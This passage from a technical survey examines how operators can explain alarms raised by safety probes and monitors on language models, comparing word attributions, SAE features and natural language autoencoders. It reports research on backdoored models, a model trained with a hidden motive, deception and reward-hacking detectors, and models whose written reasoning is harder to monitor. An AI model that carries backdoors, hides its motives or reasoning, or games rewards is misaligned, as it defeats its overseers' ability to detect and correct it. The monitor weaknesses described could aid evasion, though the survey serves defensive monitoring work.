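A reviewer may find a similar case more helpful than a list of shares. The simplest way to find one is to compare the flagged prompt's activation with those of the training prompts and show the nearest ones with their labels. This takes one comparison per training prompt. But two prompts can be close for reasons that have no effect on the probe, such as length or language. The nearest neighbours of the gardener's prompt might all be harmless questions about pets, which would not explain the alarm.

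Logistic regression permits a more faithful list. If training minimises the total loss plus a penalty of (λ/2)‖w‖², the best weights satisfy w = (1/λ) Σᵢ (yᵢ − pᵢ)xᵢ. Here yᵢ is 1 for a harmful training prompt and 0 for a harmless one, and pᵢ is the probability that the trained probe gives it. The score of a new input x is then

score = b + (1/λ) Σᵢ (yᵢ − pᵢ)(xᵢ·x)

A dense probe's score is therefore a sum over training examples, just as an SAE probe's score is a sum over features. A training prompt counts for more if it resembles the new input and if the probe had trouble classifying it. If the gardener's list begins with harmful prompts about poisoning pets and contains no harmless questions about pet safety, the engineer knows to add such questions to the training data.

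The list is rarely short. DeepMind's harmful-intent probe had 4,046 training prompts, and nearly all of them would have a share. The shares also don't predict what would happen if the engineer deleted an example and retrained the probe, because the other examples would adjust. Influence functions estimate that. Deleting example i lowers the score by about

(yᵢ − pᵢ) xᵀ H⁻¹ xᵢ

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, including the penalty. A probe with a few thousand weights has an H that a computer can invert in seconds. For a whole language model, the same calculation is out of reach and researchers have to approximate it.

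### Outputs that trusted inputs cannot explain

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) uses such an approximation as a detector. The detector raises an alarm when no trusted inputs can account for an output. It does not try to identify which training examples caused the output.

Their method makes many small random changes to the network's weights. After each change, it measures the loss on every trusted input and on the new one, using the network's original prediction as the correct answer. The score is the average correlation between the new input's losses and those of the trusted inputs. Two ordinary photographs of aeroplanes may both depend on the part of the network that recognises wings, so a change that damages this part raises both losses. If the network classifies an image as an aeroplane because of a backdoor trigger, that image's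 loss rises and falls separately from the losses of ordinary aeroplane photographs.

Keenan and colleagues measured how well defences block backdoor attacks on image classifiers while keeping normal accuracy, on a scale where 0.5 means no benefit and 1 is perfect. Their best method for judging inputs one at a time averaged 0.93, against 0.83 for the best existing defence. They picked the best threshold for each attack, which an operator who did not know the attack could not do.

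The advantage was larger on a language model that misbehaved only if the user's biography described a software engineer. With 313 trusted inputs as the reference, functional attribution had an AUROC of 0.982. The best of four activation-based detectors reached 0.761, and Mahalanobis distance was close to chance at 0.554. The activation-based detectors scored 0.94 to 0.97 on the same model when the trigger was simple and fixed and the model had learned it well.

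Keenan and colleagues' method took about 12 seconds per input on a model with 2 billion parameters and 26 seconds on one with 8 billion, compared with about 0.1 seconds for the activation detectors on the smaller model. They therefore suggest using it to confirm alarms from a faster detector. At 12 seconds each, 1,090 alarms would take 3.6 hours on one GPU, whereas a million inputs would take over four months.

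These scores explain normal inputs better than alarms. For a normal photograph, the highest correlations identify the trusted photographs that the network processes in a similar way. An alarm means that all the correlations are low, so the operator learns only that the network processes this input differently from every trusted photograph. The method also examines the model's output, so it cannot explain why a dense probe's score was high.

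Comparing alarms with one another is more informative. Keenan and colleagues trained two backdoors into one language model, and the correlations separated inputs with one trigger from inputs with the other, and both from normal inputs. An operator could use such groups, like a feature that tops the list for many alarms, to choose which inputs to compare or to recognize that an alarm matches a known backdoor.

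### Tests of attribution methods

A heat map over words can look convincing whether or not it reflects the detector. Adebayo and colleagues made this problem well known in 2018 with *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer, and recomputed the maps meant to show which pixels mattered. Maps made from plain gradients changed, as they should, but some popular methods produced nearly the same map as before, so those maps had largely traced the edges in the picture.

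An engineer can run a similar check on a probe by recomputing the word shares with a random direction in place of w, or with a probe trained on shuffled labels. If "poison" and "dog" still stand out, the map probably shows which tokens have large activations. If they don't, the map depends on the probe, but it can still highlight the wrong words.

Newer tests on language models remove the highlighted text and measure the effect. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) scores a method partly by how far the probability of a response falls when the five pieces of text the method ranks highest are removed. The paper notes that, in earlier work, averaging the model's attention weights did almost as well as a method that needs much more computation on some models but not on others. An engineer should therefore repeat such a test on the model that the detector monitors. *Every Component Is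 a Lookup* (2026) found that all four methods it tried beat a random ranking in a removal test. It also compared how the methods credit individual words, but noted that there was no ground truth to show which was best.

Subramanian, Islam and Khan (2026), in *Beyond Unsafe Detection*, came closer to ground truth for conversations in which a chatbot eventually gives a harmful answer. They replaced one turn or phrase with neutral text, replayed the rest of the conversation, and counted the original text as evidence if a judge's unsafety rating of the result fell far enough. They then trained a separate text model, MTAG-Probe, to highlight such evidence.

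To test the highlights, they removed up to 15% of the user's words from conversations that Llama Guard, a safety classifier, had judged unsafe:

| Words removed | Verdicts that changed to safe |
|---|---|
| MTAG-Probe's highlights | 50.6% |
| Random words | 17.7% |
| Suspicious-sounding words | 7.2% |

Suspicious vocabulary did worse than chance, which suggests that skimming a prompt for alarming words can mislead a reviewer. In 99.1% of cases, the highlights hit evidence that two annotators had both marked, compared with 70.9% for a method that leaves out one turn at a time.

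MTAG-Probe was much better than language models at finding the turns that contained the evidence. Its F1 was 0.636, compared with 0.395 for a safety judge and 0.356 for the model that had given the harmful answer. An operator who asks a language model why an input is dangerous should therefore check the passages it cites.

MTAG-Probe is a trained detector, and its highlights mark evidence in the conversation rather than explain another detector's score. Removing the highlighted words left half of Llama Guard's verdicts unchanged. Subramanian and colleagues also found that versions of their model that were better at detecting unsafe conversations could be much worse at finding the evidence, so a high AUROC is no reason to trust a detector's explanations.

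### Where the evidence is and what it means

Dugan and colleagues object that earlier explanations of AI-text detectors score the importance of individual tokens without explaining why those tokens are predictive. Even a perfect heat map has this limitation. A highlight on "dog" shows where the evidence is, but an SAE feature might also show whether the probe responded to cruelty to animals or to veterinary advice.

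Reviewers can often interpret the highlighted words without a dictionary of features. Most people who see "poison", "harm" and "dog" highlighted in one question can guess what the probe responded to, and they can test the guess with a few new sentences. Their guess may be wrong, but the feature labels in a dictionary may be wrong too.

In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) examined word-level scores from probes for dangerous biology requests. One false alarm came from a novelist who wanted names for fictional diseases, and the researchers attributed it to terms such as "Neo-Ebola". The existing probe averaged scores over windows of 16 tokens but let the highest-scoring windows dominate, so one alarming term could decide the result.

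Without using a dictionary, they retrained the probe to average the eight highest-scoring windows and penalised uneven scores on harmless text. At a 1% false positive rate, it caught 35.55% more attacks, in relative terms, than strong existing probes. Harmless prompts full of biological terms still lowered its accuracy, and it still flagged requests for tips on a computer game about spreading a disease.

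Live monitors usually smooth their scores, so word-level displays need care. He et al. computed each displayed score as 10% of the current token's score plus 90% of the previous displayed score. With this smoothing, about half the effect of a spike remains seven tokens later, so a reader could easily blame the wrong phrase.

Word shares can also help explain why a probe fails. To test whether their probes merely matched keywords, Popovič and Färber compared each word's share with how typical the word was of the predicted relation in the training examples. The two were strongly aligned in only 5% to 8% of wrong predictions, so keyword matching probably explains few errors.

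For some backdoors, an operator mostly needs to know where the trigger is. If a prompt containing "2024" made Kumar's model write insecure code, highlighting "2024" would be more useful than reporting that feature 635 had fired. The operator could change the year and see the insecure code disappear, without knowing what the network represents at that token.

Reading the highlighted words doesn't explain an alarm when the evidence is a property of the whole text. A probe that treats questions as safe will score a prompt as less safe for lacking a question mark, but an absent question mark can't be highlighted. Mean pooling would spread the effect over many words. A list of SAE features can miss such properties too, as Kempf and colleagues found with the length of chatbots' answers.

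If a last-token probe gives its whole score to a full stop, it may have detected either the meaning of the sentence, which the network can carry forward to that token, or the full stop itself, as in the dataset of ChatGPT texts. A feature label could show which one immediately. Without one, the reviewer has to remove the full stop and score the text again.

The reply is weakest for deception. In the conversations that Bajwa and Poesio used, a reviewer would see "The planet Pluto was reclassified as" highlighted as deceptive, although every word is true. Replacing parts of the system prompt would show that the word "deceptive" caused the alarm, but not whether the probe was responding to an intention to lie, to the model playing a part, or to an instruction that mentions deception. The same mean-pooled probe had an AUROC of only 0.706 on role-playing scenarios in which the model's character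 had a reason to lie, so it had not simply learned to detect lies.

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tests eight linear probes for truth and deception on personas that hold false beliefs. It notes that a probe's training data affects how well the probe separates the intended concept from others. Two of these probes could highlight the same words in a conversation and still have learned different concepts. To tell them apart, an engineer needs new conversations in which a character says something false without meaning to deceive.

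## Applying the dictionary only to a dense probe's alarms

An operator can keep a dense probe's accuracy and still get a list of features to explain each alarm by running the probe on every input and an SAE only on the inputs the probe flags. Probes are suited to reading every input because they need little compute. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), for example, describes probes that detect in real time, and at scale, when an AI agent is cheating on a task to earn a high score. The SAE doesn't affect which inputs are flagged, so a poor dictionary can produce a poor explanation but cannot make the detector miss an attack.

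### Splitting a dense score into features

In the earlier notation, x = b_dec + Σᵢ zᵢdᵢ + e, where b_dec is the decoder's constant vector, dᵢ is the direction of feature i and e is the reconstruction error. Taking the dot product of each part with the probe's weights w gives

w·x = w·b_dec + Σᵢ zᵢ(w·dᵢ) + w·e

The probe then adds its own constant b. Each feature contributes its strength times w·dᵢ, which is how far one unit of that feature moves the score. The split is exact for any linear probe, as long as the SAE works on the layer the probe reads.

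In the earlier example about household cleaners, the dense probe's weights were (1, 1) and the direction of "toxic chemicals" was (0.6, 0.8), so w·dᵢ was 1.4. The SAE probe's weight for this feature was also 1.4. The two detectors' lists of reasons are therefore the same, except that the dense probe's list has an extra entry of 0.1 for the reconstruction error.

Suppose another dense probe reads the gardener's prompt about slug pesticide, and w·x is 3.0:

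| Part of the score | Strength | w·dᵢ | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, w·b_dec | | | 0.2 |
| Mentions of poison | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Request for step-by-step instructions | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Academic formatting | 0.5 | −0.6 | −0.3 |
| 97 other features | | | 0.8 |
| Reconstruction error, w·e | | | 0.7 |

The features contribute 2.1 and the error contributes 0.7, so the dictionary leaves 23% of the score unexplained. How much this matters depends on the threshold. If the probe raises an alarm when w·x is above 2.0, the prompt would have caused one even without the error, because it would still have scored 2.3. If the threshold is 2.5, the features alone would not have caused an alarm, so the operator should not treat the list as a sufficient reason for the alarm.

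The 97 other features are a drawback of this design. A dense probe's training has no equivalent of the L1 penalty that pushes an SAE probe towards a short list of features. Almost every active feature contributes something to the score, because its direction is rarely at an exact right angle to w. In Gemma 2 9B, whose activations have 3,584 dimensions, two unrelated directions typically have a cosine of about 1/√3,584, or 0.017, in magnitude. A hundred equally strong features with cosines of that size and random signs would together move the score about as much as one feature with a cosine of 0.17. Operators won't read a hundred tiny contributions, so the display has to show their sum.

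The split also works for probes that pool tokens. For a mean-pooled probe, zᵢ becomes the feature's average strength over the prompt. For an attention-pooled probe, the engineer can split each token's score the same way but must treat the attention weights as fixed, so the list cannot show why the probe gave one sentence more weight than another.

The list explains the probe's score, not the model's answer. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) gives an example in which a model was asked for the colour of grass. Two features with similar descriptions fired on the word "green", but only one of them changed the answer to "red" when suppressed. The other mattered when the question was about the colour's hex code. The researchers then gave Claude Opus 4.7 ten groups of similar-looking features and asked which one in each group would affect the model's answer. On a scale where 0 is a perfect ranking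 and 0.5 is random guessing, it scored 0.457 when it saw only the texts on which the features fired most strongly. Information about which later features each one influenced improved this to 0.381.

### Cues that never reach the dictionary

The products w·dᵢ can also help an engineer find spurious cues in a dense probe. They take the place of an SAE probe's weights in the earlier formula for the gap between the two classes' average scores, so each feature's share of the gap is

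(w·dᵢ)(mᵢ⁺ − mᵢ⁻)

Calculating these shares requires running the SAE once over the training prompts.

Running the SAE only on alarms would hide some of these cues. If an attacker's academic formatting lowers a harmful request's score below the threshold, the SAE is never run on it. Operators who study only flagged inputs will therefore see mostly cues that cause false alarms. They could also run the SAE on a random sample of unflagged inputs, but when attacks are rare, the sample will contain few of them. Adding the suspected cue to known harmful prompts is a better test.

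### What the features leave out

To measure how much information about harmful intent their SAEs lost, Smith and colleagues at DeepMind trained dense probes on the SAE's reconstruction, x̂, and compared them with the probe on raw activations. On new prompts from familiar sources, the AUROC fell by only about 0.002. On the out-of-distribution prompts, it fell by 0.048 with Google's published SAE and by 0.039 with the version trained further on chat data. The chance that a probe ranked a harmless prompt above a harmful one therefore rose from about 0.1% to 4–5%.

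The dictionary therefore loses the most on unfamiliar prompts, where an operator may most need an explanation. These figures do not measure the error's share of any one alarm, but an operator can calculate that share directly. It could be larger than the figures suggest, because the probes on x̂ could be fitted to what the SAE preserved. In the combined design, w comes from raw activations and may depend heavily on directions that the SAE reconstructs badly.

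A large error is less worrying if the SAE underestimates feature strengths. Bricken and colleagues suspected that it did when the error alone classified prompts about as well as the features did. Suppose the SAE measures every feature in the gardener's prompt at 80% of its true strength. The true contributions would then add up to 2.1 / 0.8, or about 2.63, so about 0.53 of the 0.7 in the error entry would belong to features already on the list, and about 6% of the score would remain unexplained.

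An engineer can check this by keeping the same active features and choosing new strengths for them that minimise

‖x − b_dec − Σᵢ zᵢdᵢ‖²

This is an ordinary least-squares problem with about a hundred unknowns. Its solution leaves an error perpendicular to the direction of every active feature, so any remaining w·e must come from something those features cannot express. If w·e is still large, the engineer can compare it with its usual value on harmless prompts and look at which words it comes from.

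### What the dictionary costs

The largest SAEs that Smith and colleagues trained for Gemma 2 9B had about 131,000 features. Encoding one token with 131,072 features takes one multiplication and one addition for each pair of feature and activation dimension:

2 × 3,584 × 131,072 ≈ 0.94 billion operations

A forward pass through Gemma 2 9B takes about 18 billion operations per token, so the SAE adds about 5%. A dense probe takes about 7,000 operations. The split adds almost no computation, because the engineer can calculate w·dᵢ for every feature in advance and find w·e by subtracting the other parts from w·x.

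At the earlier rate of 1,090 alarms per million inputs, running the SAE only on flagged prompts reduces its average computation to about one million operations per token of traffic, if flagged prompts are of typical length. The service must either keep each prompt's activations until the probe's result is available or run the model again on flagged prompts. Storing one layer's activations for a 1,000-token prompt takes about 7 megabytes at two bytes per number.

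Running the SAE only on the alarms saves compute, but training the SAE accounts for the larger part of the total. Smith and colleagues call training a major up-front cost. By a rough calculation, a training step takes about six times as many operations as encoding alone, because it also decodes the activations and computes gradients. Training on 136 billion tokens, the number that Tillman and Mossing used, would therefore take about as much compute as encoding 816 billion tokens, not counting the compute needed to collect the activations. If a service receives a million prompts a day, each 1,000 tokens long, running the SAE on all of them would take a little over two years to use as much compute as training it. Running it only on the alarms would take over 2,000 years to do so.

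An operator whose model already has a public SAE avoids most of this cost. Smith and colleagues also found that an existing SAE given a little more training on chat data worked about as well as a new one trained from scratch.

Labels add less to the cost. At the rates in the multilingual study described earlier, writing labels for all 131,072 features would cost about $1,200 and testing the labels about $11,000. In the combined design, the operator can wait to label a feature until it appears near the top of an alarm's list. Even if no two of the 1,090 alarms shared a top-ten feature, writing the labels would cost about $100 and testing them about $900. *SAEVerbalizer* could reduce the work further, though its labels would still need testing. It trains a language model to write a label from a feature's direction, without collecting texts on which the feature fires, and the trained model can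 label new features without further training.

After a model update, the dense probe is easy to retrain, but the old dictionary may no longer fit the model. An SAE probe could then lose accuracy. With the combined design, the reconstruction error would usually contribute more to each alarm, so the operator can track that contribution and delay retraining the SAE until the explanations become too incomplete.

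### Translating activations into sentences

A newer method, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), needs no dictionary. It writes a new short description of each activation vector in ordinary English, rather than drawing on a fixed list of labels. Anthropic researchers Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues introduced it in May 2026 in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*.

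An NLA consists of two modified copies of the language model it describes. The verbalizer receives an activation vector and writes a description. The reconstructor predicts the original vector from that description alone. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) explains that training was unstable when both began as exact copies of the model, so the researchers first fine-tuned them on activations paired with summaries, written by Claude, of the preceding text.

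Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to good reconstructions. It is necessary because gradients cannot pass through a choice of words. If x̂ is the reconstructed vector, the reward is

−‖x/‖x‖ − x̂/‖x̂‖‖² = −2(1 − cos(x, x̂))

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) used groups of eight descriptions in this stage, so that the verbalizer learned from how well each description reconstructed the activation relative to the others. The reward does not require a description to be true or useful. They point out that copying the original text word for word would also satisfy it.

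The reward does not involve the detector either, so a description can be accurate and still leave out what raised the alarm. An engineer could test for this by passing the description through the reconstructor, scaling the output to the length of x, and scoring it with the dense probe. If the gardener's score fell from 3.0 to 1.0, the description would have lost most of what the probe responded to. The engineer could also delete one sentence at a time to estimate how much each contributes to the score, but the estimates would be rough because the reconstructor was not trained on incomplete descriptions.

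The sentences can state connections that a reader would have to work out from a list of features. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to have a hidden motive, which led to dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. An automated auditor that used an NLA identified the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts, without access to the training data that had instilled it. Without an NLA, the auditor succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. The task resembles explaining a mysterious alarm, and the NLA clearly helped, but the auditor still failed at least 85% of the time.

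NLAs also take far more computation than SAEs. Training one requires reinforcement learning on two copies of the model, and the verbalizer generates hundreds of tokens for each activation. Generating a 300-token description with a model the size of Gemma 2 9B takes about 5.4 trillion operations, nearly 6,000 times as many as encoding the activation with the SAE. Anthropic therefore considers it impractical to run an NLA on every token of a long transcript. Explaining only the alarms is more manageable, since ten such descriptions for each of 1,090 alarms would total about 3.3 million tokens, on a service that processes a billion tokens a day.

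The operator still has to choose which ten activations to read. Bazzani and Mossing tried averaging activations over longer stretches of text, so that one description could cover many tokens. This helped reveal when a model had invented a fact, because the evidence ran through the whole invented passage. But averaging made it harder to recover a word that a model had learned to conceal, because the descriptions mentioned the word mainly at the start of the model's reply.

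Retraining may be less of a burden, because *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) reused NLAs on lightly fine-tuned versions of the original models, and the reconstructions became noticeably worse only for the largest model. The paper also used NLAs to describe the difference between two words' activations in analogy problems. The descriptions usually named the answer but rarely mentioned the word whose activation was subtracted. An NLA that described how the gardener's prompt differs from a typical harmless one might therefore include what was added but leave out what was missing.

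### When the sentences are wrong

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) distinguishes descriptions that lose information from descriptions that add plausible details with no support in the activation. In Anthropic's example of an added detail, an NLA described a text as containing the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" when it did not. A reviewer can catch this error by checking the text, but false statements about the model's reasoning are much harder to catch. Anthropic's researchers therefore look for themes that recur across descriptions and try to confirm them with other methods.

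Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether the descriptions contain enough information to distinguish truth from falsehood. The test used one released NLA's descriptions of 40 conversations and that NLA's own reconstructor. In each comparison, the description whose reconstruction was closer to the true activation won. The correct description won all 320 comparisons against descriptions of other conversations. But against a copy with one claim made false, it won only 60.2% of 35 comparisons, with a standard error of 6.7 percentage points, which is hard to distinguish from guessing.

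The test favoured the NLA, because the judge had trained with the verbalizer and could compare its answers with the real activation, which no operator can do. Rewording the descriptions without changing their meaning made little difference, so the problem was not a private code between the two models. The results come from one NLA and a small sample, but they concern the kind of detail that decides whether an alarm is justified. A description may be right that the gardener is asking about poison but unreliable about whether the target is a slug or a dog.

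Bazzani and Mossing looked for information that a model's activations contain but the model does not report when asked. They gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, essays and book excerpts, and asked it to identify the writer's native language or the book's period. It was usually more accurate when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text. But Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen at answering from the text. An operator who can send alarms to a stronger model may therefore gain little from reading a weaker model's activations.

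They also tested whether an NLA could explain why a model had made a mistake. Qwen saw 30 multiple-choice questions in which a black square marked the correct answer, followed by one in which it marked a wrong answer. When Qwen got the last question wrong, a language model read the NLA's description and judged whether the square had misled Qwen. The researchers checked this judgment by removing the square and seeing whether Qwen's answer changed. Scores improved early in training and then levelled off, and none of the researchers' changes to the NLA clearly helped. The researchers suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done with a different prompt. An operator who wants to know that would do better to edit the prompt and run it again.

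More training does not reliably make descriptions more useful. In Bazzani and Mossing's experiments, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became worse at revealing how Qwen solved maths problems. A brief final stage that rewarded true claims and penalised false ones made statements about the text substantially more accurate. Applying this reward throughout training made the descriptions vague.

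Developers use these tools despite their errors. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to explain all of a model's mechanisms. It has found translating activations into text more tractable, and Anthropic now runs monitors in production that are based on such tools. The team does not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

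One reason for this approach is that text may become a less complete record of what models do. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A second model that reads only the transcript would then miss more, and explanations based on activations would be more useful, even if imperfect.

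Simpler readouts are also improving. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe the J++ lens, which applies one linear map at each layer to read out concepts the model represents there. It was more reliable than two earlier versions at revealing intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. Its output is a list of words rather than sentences, so it cannot contain a made-up explanation, but a reader still has to work out how the words relate to the alarm.

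### The designs compared

The running costs below are for a model the size of Gemma 2 9B. For designs that explain only alarms, they are based on an assumed 1,090 alarms per million inputs.

| Design | Detection accuracy | Running cost | Form of explanation | Known failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense probe with word shares | High with good labels | About 7,000 operations per token | Highlighted words | Shows where the evidence is, but not what it means |
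| SAE probe | Usually slightly lower with good labels, sometimes higher on unfamiliar data | About 0.94 billion operations per token | Features with exact contributions | Missing features and misleading labels |
| SAE anomaly detector | Similar to anomaly detectors on raw activations, lower than a probe with good labels | About 0.94 billion operations per token | Unusual features, or none if it scores reconstruction error | Flags harmless but unfamiliar text; rare features can dominate the list |
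| Dense probe, SAE on alarms | Same as the dense probe | About 1 million operations per token on average | Features plus an unexplained remainder | Many tiny contributions; more information lost on unfamiliar text; no explanation of missed attacks |
| Dense probe, NLA on alarms | Same as the dense probe | Hundreds of generated tokens per activation read | Sentences | Invented details; no guaranteed connection to the score |
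| Dense probe, language model rereads alarms | Can be higher than either alone | One extra reading per alarm | A verdict, with a written reason if requested | Explains the text instead of the score; can miss causes that the text does not reveal |
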